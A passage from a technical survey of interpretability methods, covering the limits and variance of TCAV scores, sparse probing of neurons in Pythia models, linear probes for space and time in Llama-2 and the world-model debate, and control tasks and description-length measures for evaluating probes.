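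A derivative measures only the effect of a very small step from an image's activations. Suppose the zebra logit rises with the strength of the stripes, s, until s reaches 1 and then stays level, and suppose every zebra photograph has s = 2. A small increase in s doesn't change the logit, so all the derivatives are zero and so is the TCAV score, even though removing the stripes completely would lower the logit. A concept that lowers the logit in every photograph also gets a score of zero.

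TCAV also measures the effect on one logit at a time, while the network's prediction depends on how the logits compare. In a network with only the classes "zebra" and "horse", a step along the CAV might raise the zebra logit by 0.1 and the horse logit by 0.5. The TCAV derivative for "zebra" would then be positive, even though the probability of "zebra" would fall.

Finally, a step along the CAV may differ from the change that stripes produce in the activations. If the CAV comes from classifier weights, the derivative can include the network's response to something else, such as contrast in the earlier example. A CAV can also be entangled with another concept, and the score then includes the effect of both.

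A high TCAV score therefore means only that, for most of the tested images, a tiny step in this direction at this layer would raise this logit. To find out how much the output depends on the concept, researchers have to make larger changes to the activations or images. Kim and colleagues compared TCAV with an approximate ground truth in an experiment with captioned images, which is covered with the later checks on the method.

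### Unstable signs

TCAV scores can change from run to run because each run draws different random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how this variation depends on N, the number of random images per run. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions and with the positive examples fixed, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, so using ten times as many random images reduces it to a tenth.

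They then varied N from 10 to 300 and trained 50 CAVs at each value, repeating the experiment ten times. The experiments covered classifiers of images, text and tables, and models that combine images and text. CAV variance fell roughly as 1/N in every setting, but the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same in most of them.

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to images whose derivative is close to zero. For such an image, a slight change in the CAV can flip the derivative's sign and move the image's contribution to the score from 0 to 1. If the true derivative is exactly zero, the estimated sign is equally likely to come out positive or negative, however accurate the CAV becomes. All images in a run share the same CAV, so their signs may flip together and the errors may not cancel out.

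They recommend dividing the available random images among several runs and averaging the TCAV scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. For a stable CAV, for example to steer a model, they recommend putting as many random images as possible into one run and using the difference in means.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to split, because smaller runs produce noisier CAVs and noise pulls the average score towards 0.5. They replace the count of positive signs with a smooth function. Each image contributes Φ(αS), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and α sets how sharply the contribution rises from 0 to 1. An image with S = 0 contributes 0.5, and the method approaches ordinary TCAV as α becomes very large.

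To analyse this, they model the estimate of S for one image as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√N, where N now counts all the examples in the probe dataset. Each entry in the table gives the mean score and its standard deviation over repeated draws of the examples, calculated from their formulas for a single image and 400 examples.

| Method | Slightly positive derivative (μ/σ = 0.1) | Zero derivative (μ = 0) |
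|---|---|---|
| One CAV from all 400 examples | 0.98 ± 0.15 | 0.50 ± 0.50 |
| Average of 16 runs with 25 examples each | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.50 ± 0.13 |
| α-TCAV with the same mean as the 16 runs | 0.69 ± 0.09 | 0.50 ± 0.10 |
| α-TCAV with α = √N/σ | 0.92 ± 0.13 | 0.50 ± 0.29 |

Averaging 16 runs makes the score much more stable when the derivative is zero. When the derivative is slightly positive, the main effect of averaging is to move the score from 0.98 to 0.69. Both papers are right about the quantity they examine. Wenkmann and Garreau want a score that changes little between runs, while Schnoor and colleagues also want it to be close to the score from a noise-free CAV. If stability is the only aim, the method in the third row of the table works better than averaging and needs only one CAV.

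With α = √N/σ, the score is the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the estimate and no prior preference for any value. For a whole class, the method divides each image's derivative by its own standard error before applying Φ, then averages the results. The score still doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the zebra logit became ten times as steep, the derivatives and their standard errors would both grow tenfold, leaving the score unchanged. A tiny effect can get a score near 1 if the CAV is precise enough. The calibration relies on the Gaussian model and on a good estimate of how much the CAV varies.

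### Other variants and uses since 2025

Training hundreds of classifiers for every concept and layer takes time. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces each classifier with the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of all examples. The result is a positive multiple of the difference in means, so it gives the same signs and the same TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of about 46 times. *FastCAV* used the extra speed to follow concepts through the layers of a ResNet-50 during training.

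*GCAV* (2025) tries to make TCAV scores comparable between layers, because scores from different layers can contradict each other. It builds one global vector for a concept, and a trained decoder converts this vector into a direction for each layer. It then calculates TCAV scores as usual, using each layer's own gradient. Because all the directions come from the same vector, agreement between layers is weaker confirmation than it would be with separately trained CAVs.

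*A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) applies a variant called Robust TCAV to networks that predict from landscape images whether a species group, such as Plecoptera (stoneflies), lives in a place. One of the concepts it tests is "road". Robust TCAV uses the difference in means and sets a threshold of 0.05 on the derivatives. If only derivatives above 0.05 counted as positive, the five zebra photographs would score 0.6, because the one at exactly 0.05 would no longer count. Multiplying the derivatives by ten would bring the score back to 0.8. A threshold excludes very small effects, but the result depends on the scale of the logit and the activations. To rank the concepts, the study compared them in pairs and counted how often each had the higher relative score.

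TCAV also works on networks that do not classify images, as long as the output is a single number with a gradient. Wenkmann and Garreau used it on a text classifier for film reviews, with lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they replaced the class logit with the similarity between a zebra photograph and the words "a photo of a zebra".

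*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for explaining networks that analyse tissue images, describes TCAV as "largely research-focused". The review recommends testing several sets of positive examples at several layers, and checking the CAVs on held-out images from other hospitals or scanners. It also recommends including concepts that should have no effect on the diagnosis. If such a concept gets a high score, the CAV may be overfitted or reflect a spurious correlation in the images.

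## Probing studies of language models: sparse probing and its findings

Unlike TCAV, most probing studies of language models first test whether a probe can read a labelled concept from the activations, and sometimes how few neurons it needs. They test whether the concept affects the output only afterwards, if at all. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues searched for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (learned weights). All seven learned from the same text in the same order, so differences between them mostly reflect size.

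The concepts came in ten collections: the language of a speech in the European Parliament, the programming language of a file, the source of a document, parts of speech, grammatical relations, word forms such as verb tense, plain-text properties such as capital letters, compound words, elements of scientific papers, and facts about people.

The team probed MLP neurons rather than the residual stream. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors aligning concepts with single neurons. The residual stream has no such function, so there is little reason to expect any one of its coordinates to be meaningful by itself.

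### Choosing k neurons

A sparse probe is a linear probe in which at most k weights are nonzero. With k = 1, it uses only the neuron that best predicts the label, and raising k shows how many neurons are needed to predict the label well. Each layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 MLP neurons, so there are about 7 × 10¹¹ possible sets of three neurons and 10²⁹ sets of eight. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

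Scoring each neuron separately and keeping the k best is a shortcut that can miss the best set of k neurons. Two high-scoring neurons may carry the same information, and a neuron with no signal of its own can still help by cancelling noise. The contrast reading in the earlier worked example helped in this way, but it would have ranked last if each reading had been scored separately.

Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the k neurons a probe uses. The simplest ranks neurons by the difference between their average activation on positive and on negative examples. Another ranks them by mutual information, which measures how much information a neuron's activation gives about the label. A third trains a probe on many neurons with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, then keeps the neurons with the largest weights. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of k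 neurons and can prove that the set it finds is the best. It repeatedly solves an easier problem that bounds how good any set could be, and tightens the bound until the best set found so far reaches it. For every method, the team then retrained an ordinary logistic regression on the chosen neurons. The table gives F1 on held-out data, averaged over models and concepts, with the best layer for each.

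| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference between averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Largest penalised weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

The fastest method did almost as well as the slowest. However, every method worked from a shortlist of the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference between averages, which would have excluded a neuron like the contrast reading. This shortlist may partly explain why the methods performed so similarly. The optimal search considered only the top 50 neurons, so "optimal" means optimal among those 50, and it often hit its one-minute time limit.

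For larger k, the team used adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest and repeats. One run therefore produces a probe for each value of k along the way, from 256 down to 1 in their case.

### What the negative examples rule out

The selection method made little difference, but the choice of negative examples can change what a probe finds. In the "is a politician" case described earlier, neither other people's names nor random words were enough on their own. An analyst can use both and add the names of political parties, but can only add negative examples for confusions they have thought of.

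Gurnee and colleagues built some of these precautions into their datasets. For "social security", 2,000 short passages ended with the phrase, 4,000 ended with "social" followed by some other word, and 4,000 ended with "security" after some other word, so neither word alone could give the answer. For verb tense, the negative examples were other verbs. For facts about people, the probe used only the surname, since a first name often reveals gender. For French speeches, the negative examples were speeches in eight other languages, which rules out a direction for "not in English". But all the speeches came from one parliament, and the team warns that a probe might have detected their shared style or topics instead.

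Precision and recall can expose a remaining mismatch between neurons and standard grammatical categories. When the team searched the 6.9-billion-parameter model for passive verbs, they found a neuron with high recall and low precision. It responded to every passive verb, but also to prepositions next to them and to some other past participles. A search for verbs in general found a neuron with high precision and low recall, which responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passives.

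Superposition can also cause low precision, because a neuron that takes part in it responds to many unrelated things and so has false positives. All the neurons for compound words had higher recall than precision, probably because of superposition.

### Compound words in superposition

Compound words are a natural place to look for superposition. The model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something quite different from its parts. Text contains far more such phrases than a layer has neurons. Different two-word phrases also cannot end at the same token, so two of them never interfere by being present at once, which is the most harmful kind of interference.

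Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words and found many single neurons that almost perfectly distinguished a phrase from its near misses. On ordinary text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of other phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons isolates "social security" because each neuron responds to a different collection of other phrases. If each neuron has a value of 1 for every phrase it responds to and 0 for the rest, "social security" scores 3 and most other phrases score at most 1, so a threshold of 2 separates it from most of the others.

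Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the examples that activate it most. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples for one such neuron were the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". An analyst who read only those examples would have concluded that the neuron detects a German word and missed everything else it responds to.

These results could also arise if the network represented the phrases along arbitrary directions unrelated to the neurons. To test this, the team compared the 50 best single neurons in a layer with the 50 best random combinations of neurons. The single neurons predicted the phrases better, so the network seems to represent them with small groups of neurons.

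The team also looked for traces of superposition in the weights. Their argument starts with n phrases in two dimensions, placed at equal angles around a circle of radius α. To read out a phrase, the network projects the activation onto that phrase's vector, adds a constant b and sets negative results to zero. When a phrase is present, its own reading is α² + b, and that of its nearest neighbour is α² cos(2π/n) + b. These come out as exactly 1 and 0 if

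α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −α² cos(2π/n).

For five phrases, α² is 1.45 and b is −0.45. For 100 phrases, α² is 507 and b is −506. Packing in more phrases requires larger weights and more strongly negative constants, and this combination is far more common in the first quarter of the Pythia models' layers than in later layers. As the team says, this evidence is only suggestive. Other causes could produce the same weights, and the construction has one output neuron per phrase, so it describes how to store many phrases in few dimensions, not how to compute them with few neurons.

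Superposition is also hard to infer from probe scores because a concept that one neuron predicts poorly and several predict well may be a combination of simpler concepts. "Athlete" could be a union of concepts such as footballer and baseball player, each with its own neuron. An analyst can check for this, since only one of the neurons should respond to each athlete. "Living female footballer" could be an intersection of three properties, each with its own neuron. This case is harder to distinguish from superposition because all three neurons would respond together, much as neurons in superposition do.

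### Context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues expected properties of whole passages, such as "in French", to have dedicated neurons. These properties matter for predicting nearly every token and can occur alongside many others, so interference from sharing neurons would be harmful. The team found such neurons, mostly in the middle layers, for French, the programming language Go and US patent office documents, among others. They trained the probes on averages over passages, then recorded the French neuron's activation on each token and ruled out that it responded only to French nouns. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, so one function of these neurons may be to distinguish between uses of the same token.

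The team tested whether the models use these neurons by setting one neuron to zero for every token and measuring the change in loss, which rises as a model gives less probability to the actual next token. Zeroing each model's French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on text in other languages barely changed. So both models use the neuron for French in particular, but the larger one hardly depends on it. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect is 40 times smaller. This would be expected if the larger model spread its processing of French over proportionally more neurons, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

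Even for these neurons, the label is only approximate. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop responding inside comments. To show that a neuron responds only to French, an analyst would have to define exactly what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

Probes could predict a person's gender, occupation or whether they were alive from single neurons, but ablating one of these neurons barely changed how well the model answered questions about those facts. The model may have computed the fact in an earlier layer, or other neurons may duplicate the information.

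### More neurons, finer concepts

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per concept, but the effect of size varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people were concentrated in fewer neurons in larger models. Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with size, and some plain-text properties were most concentrated in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that increasing a model's size has two opposing effects. Larger models learn rarer concepts, so single neurons for facts appear only above a certain size. Larger models can also split a coarse concept into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting online. A probe for "in capitals" then needs more neurons in the larger model, even though that model represents capitals in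 more detail. A probe dataset that fits a small model may therefore fit a large one less well, even if its labels are correct.

Some concepts were not concentrated in any model. To tell true statements from false ones, the probes needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy in the best layer. The team doubts that even this was a representation of truth, since an unexpected completion might cause a pattern of confusion that a probe can detect. (Later work on truth and deception comes up under tests on new kinds of input.)

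### Good scores with the wrong label

The athlete neurons were really sport neurons, though their scores did not suggest this. The team discovered it by averaging each neuron's activation over every occurrence of each token in a large body of text. The probe dataset could not have revealed the mistake because it consisted of people's names.

A neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, and titles still accounted for less than half of its activations in running text. Most of the error comes from the base rate, the share of tokens that really are titles. Suppose a neuron responds to 95% of title tokens and to 1% of all others. In the probe datasets for scientific papers, about 26% of the examples were positive. With that share, precision is

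0.95 × 0.26 / (0.95 × 0.26 + 0.01 × 0.74) = 0.97,

and F1 is 0.96. In running text, titles might make up 1 token in 1,000. Precision is then

0.95 × 0.001 / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.087.

The neuron would be right about 9% of the time, although its behaviour on each kind of token had not changed. To be right half the time, it would have to respond to fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the other tokens. A dataset with a few thousand negative examples can hardly measure such a low rate, especially if the false positives come from a kind of text that random sampling seldom picks up.

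Gurnee and colleagues also used false positives to correct the title neuron's label. The neuron's activations outside paper titles were on section titles, so "title" was a better name than "paper title".

Examining a neuron's effect on the output can refine a label too. Some neurons responded to punctuation at the end of a sentence. They raised the next-token scores of most capitalised words and lowered those of most lower-case words, as shown by multiplying the neurons' output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into those scores. The lower-case words whose scores rose most included "amazon" and "wordpress", so the same neurons may also help to write web addresses, where a full stop does not end a sentence.

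All of this comes from one family of models, now small by current standards, and from concepts that are either present or absent.

### Place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed for numerical quantities. They collected names and headlines with known coordinates or dates: 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, 37,539 historical figures, 31,321 songs, films and books, and 28,389 newspaper headlines. They ran each one through Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, and recorded the residual stream activations at the last token. They then used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude, or the year, from these activations.

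They scored the probes by R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average gets 0. The table gives R² on held-out names for probes 60% of the way through each model.

| Dataset | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
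| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe with 256 neurons did barely better, and sometimes worse, so the linear probe missed little. Prompting the model for the location also made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy considerably.

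Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could get such results from a model that has no internal map. Suppose the model only represents which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe can then give each direction weights equal to the latitude and longitude of that country's centre. It will put every place at the centre of its country, and the result will look like a map of the world even though the probe learned the coordinates from its labels.

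To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data that left out one country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe usually put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Leaving out a New York borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from guessing, while leaving out historical figures from one century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. They call this weak evidence for a representation of space, and accept that the model might instead have a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders.

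They also looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Setting it to different values changed which decade the model predicted for a work's release, so the model uses this neuron for dates. The ablation results were harder to interpret. Removing one of the space neurons raised the loss most where the next token was a climate code or a temperature. When either of two time neurons was removed, the largest increases were in the titles of songs and albums, and seldom in dates. Perhaps the model uses a work's period to recall its title, but removing a neuron for pop releases would have the same effect.

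### A world model or word statistics

Gurnee and Tegmark present their results as evidence that language models learn more than a collection of superficial statistics. They wrote of "literal world models" in the first version of the paper and of "basic ingredients of a world model" in the later one. They also say that a map and a timeline are not a causal model that a system could use to predict what happens.

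The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected even that in *muddles about models*. He accepted the results but argued that a correlation with location is not a map, and he cited studies from 2009 and 2017 that had recovered geography from simpler word statistics. His colleague Ernest Davis noted that the published map places many North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. If the model used this map, its answers about distances from those cities should be wrong in the same way, which Davis thought very unlikely. This is a good test because it checks whether the model uses the map. The misplaced cities are weaker evidence, since the map shows a probe's output and the probe may have introduced the error.

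Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well word statistics alone can predict where places are and when people lived. He kept the published places, people and train-test split, but replaced Llama-2's activations with averages of static word vectors such as GloVe, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears. He also scored a predictor that is given only the true country or century and always predicts the average for that group. "Order within countries" is the correlation between predicted and true coordinates after subtracting the country averages.

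| Source of the prediction | R², latitude / longitude | Order within countries | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word averages | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 |
| True country or century only | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 / 0 | 1.00 |

Llama-2 does much better than the word averages. But a predictor with no map does better still, so an R² of 0.88 can't show that the model encodes more than approximate information about which country a place is in. Word statistics carry such information. In GloVe, for example, names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising".

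Part of Llama-2's advantage comes from identifying which place a name refers to, so Barenholtz also tried vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. For places that had a vector, R² was 0.79 on both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2. For year of death, it was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2. This comparison favours the static vectors because they are already matched to the right article, while Llama-2 has to identify the place or person from the name. Llama-2 was also more precise, with a median error of 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the static vectors.

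When a whole continent was left out of training, probes on every representation predicted its coordinates worse than a constant guess would have. This is a harsher test than leaving out one country, and R² also penalises a probe that places a region in the right direction but at the wrong distance. But when Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a country label could linearly predict, a new probe trained on the rest still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The activations therefore contain some geographic information within countries. Barenholtz concludes only that successful decoding can't settle whether language models have world models, not that they lack them.

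Word statistics can produce something so much like a map for a reason that Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out mathematically. Give each word i a position xᵢ, such as a year, and let Pᵢ be how often the word occurs. They assume that how often two words occur together depends, apart from their overall frequencies, only on the distance between their positions:

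Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ · C(|xᵢ − xⱼ|).

Word embedding models compress a table of such co-occurrences into a few main components. For evenly spaced positions on a scale that wraps around, those components are sine and cosine waves in x, with the slowest waves first. A linear probe for x then only has to add up waves. If x runs from −1 to 1,

x = (2/π) · (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first five give 0.89 and the first ten give 0.94. With r components in D dimensions, the error is proportional to r^(−1/D), so halving it takes twice as many components for a timeline (D = 1) and four times as many for a map (D = 2). The waves are slightly different for historical years, which don't wrap around, but the principle is the same. The predicted curves matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

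The pattern doesn't depend on a few informative sentences. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between names of months, and the months still formed a circle in the embeddings, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season. On this account, the statistics of text contain the map, and a model that learns them will have it in a form that a linear probe can read, so the contrast between statistics and a map is less sharp than either side of the dispute suggests. Davis's objection still applies to the open question of what the model does with the map.

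Davis also complained that the model treats longitude as running from −180 to 180 degrees without joining up, but this describes the label the researchers chose for the probe to predict. A model could represent longitude as a circle, and a probe for degrees would still find the best straight line through it. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) suggests that text-embedding models do represent longitude nonlinearly. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses a more flexible probe, which looks for any smooth functions of the year or the coordinates that a linear map can predict from the activations. On the Llama-2 data, it recovered a curve for time. The analyst still chooses "time" as the concept but no longer has to guess the scale on which the model represents it.

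### Emotion and pain in larger models

Sparse probing has since moved from neurons to the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Two studies from 2026 that Barenholtz re-examined returned to whole directions, in newer and mostly larger models. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Tagliabue and colleagues looked for pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Both studies used a difference in means, after removing the main directions in which neutral or control texts vary.

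The emotion study used short stories about a character who feels the emotion as positive examples, and forbade the writer to name the emotion or use a synonym. This should prevent a direction from merely detecting the word. But stories about grief share much of their vocabulary even without the word "grief". The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories another model had written from the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. Averages of static word vectors distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88.

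For pain, he had the original sentences, such as one about a knife slicing into a finger. Word averages separated pain from the control sentences with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. The gap was wider for intense positive experiences. All 25 models reportedly separated these from pain, while word averages reached an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71. The models' activations evidently contain information beyond the average vocabulary of a sentence.

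The pain study also shows how much the choice of negative examples can affect a direction. The negative examples for pain included sentences about fear, so subtracting their average removed much of what pain and fear share. The resulting pain direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the fear direction (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular), and Tagliabue and colleagues first argued from this that it was specific to pain. When they used neutral sentences as the baseline for both, the cosine rose to 0.58, and the cosine between pain and negative emotion in general rose from 0.21 to 0.77. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static word vectors.

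Both studies also report that changing these directions changes what the models do, and comparisons with word vectors can't explain this effect. The emotion study also includes scenarios that vary a single quantity and keep the wording almost the same, and averages of word vectors can't be tested on those. Barenholtz considers these two kinds of experiment the most likely places to find evidence about the models themselves.

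## Checks on the methods: random labels, simple baselines and models with a known answer

A probe's accuracy depends on what it learned from its labelled examples as well as on what the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a layer preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. For example, a probe that predicts a word's part of speech could use the activations only to recognise the word, and then recall the label that word had in training. High accuracy would then show that the layer identifies words, but would not be evidence about grammar.

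### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang measure this ability with control tasks, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word one of the 45 real tags at random and kept that tag the same in every sentence, so "pizza" might always be labelled a verb. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag, so it has to guess for words not in the training data. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

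All occurrences of a word have to share the same random label. If each occurrence of "pizza" had its own random label, the control would measure only guessing, because no probe could predict the labels of held-out examples.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and layers 1 and 2 add information from the surrounding words. The table shows the accuracies, in per cent, of layer 1 probes trained on 39,832 sentences.

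| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real tags may therefore come from memorising words. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right. Dropout, which switches off random inputs and neurons during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. Using fewer hidden neurons, fewer training sentences or a penalty on large weights could raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy.

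In a harder task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, such as "equipment" for "rental" in "rental equipment". In the random version, each word always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the random one. A probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the random task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Hewitt and Liang still see a use for larger probes here, because the simplest one can't extract everything that ELMo stores about sentence structure.

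Selectivity can also change how layers compare. On the real tags, a linear probe scored 97.2% on layer 1, 96.6% on layer 2 and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same layer 0 vectors. By accuracy alone, layer 2 was hardly better than the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 26.0 for layer 1 and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to recognise in layer 2, so a probe there has to get more of its accuracy from something else, perhaps grammar. They leave open whether this explains the results or layer 1 represents parts of speech better.

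### What selectivity measures

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, and the most common tag for any new word. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The control task also differs from real language because it gives each word only one tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb.

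Pimentel and colleagues also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about how to interpret a larger probe's errors. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them, which ELMo may not do. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so it should give a less misleading picture of what the layer contains.

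Another objection is to the premise that only the probe can learn random labels. Each word has a fixed random tag, and the model's activations identify the word, so the model can contribute to the control score too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the premise with a probe that trains a prompt for the frozen model instead of a classifier on its activations. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would rank it the worst of the probes compared, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

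*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the difference between a probe's losses on the two tasks is a good measure if the probe fits both about equally well. But the derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations, a premise that *Probing via Prompting* rejects. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same layer. Between layers, it also depends on how easily words can be identified from each layer's activations.

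The original method is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, applies it to part-of-speech tags. Other concepts need a different control. A passage labelled "in French" doesn't recur with the same label the way a word does, so the analyst has to work out what else a probe could exploit.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to check probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can recognise position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe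 can learn only each position's success rate. All 50 probes had a higher AUC with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't account for the scores.

Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks, and take high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That conclusion is too strong, because a control rules out only the shortcut the analyst designed it to test for. For example, a probe that had learned "not in English" instead of "in French" could be just as selective.

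### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had a trained probe that gave the correct label a probability of p, sending that label would take −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and right. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total number of bits must also account for the probe.

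In the online code, Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂ and so on, the length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ pₛ(yᵢ | aᵢ),

where pₛ is the probe trained on the first tₛ examples and i runs over the next block.

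Suppose there are 1,000 passages with yes-or-no labels. A probe for "in French" learns the concept from the first 100, then gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the rest. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits and encoding the other 900 takes 13, for a total of 113. A probe for an arbitrary property might need 500 examples to do equally well, and encoding its labels would take 507 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first needs much less data.

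The variational code directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Its training method also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's layer 1, Voita and Titov started with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. After training, these layers kept 55 and 35 neurons for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random tags.

The table gives results for the same kind of probe, with real tags before the slash and random tags after it. Code lengths are in thousands of bits. Encoding the real tags without a probe would take about 5,100.

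| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

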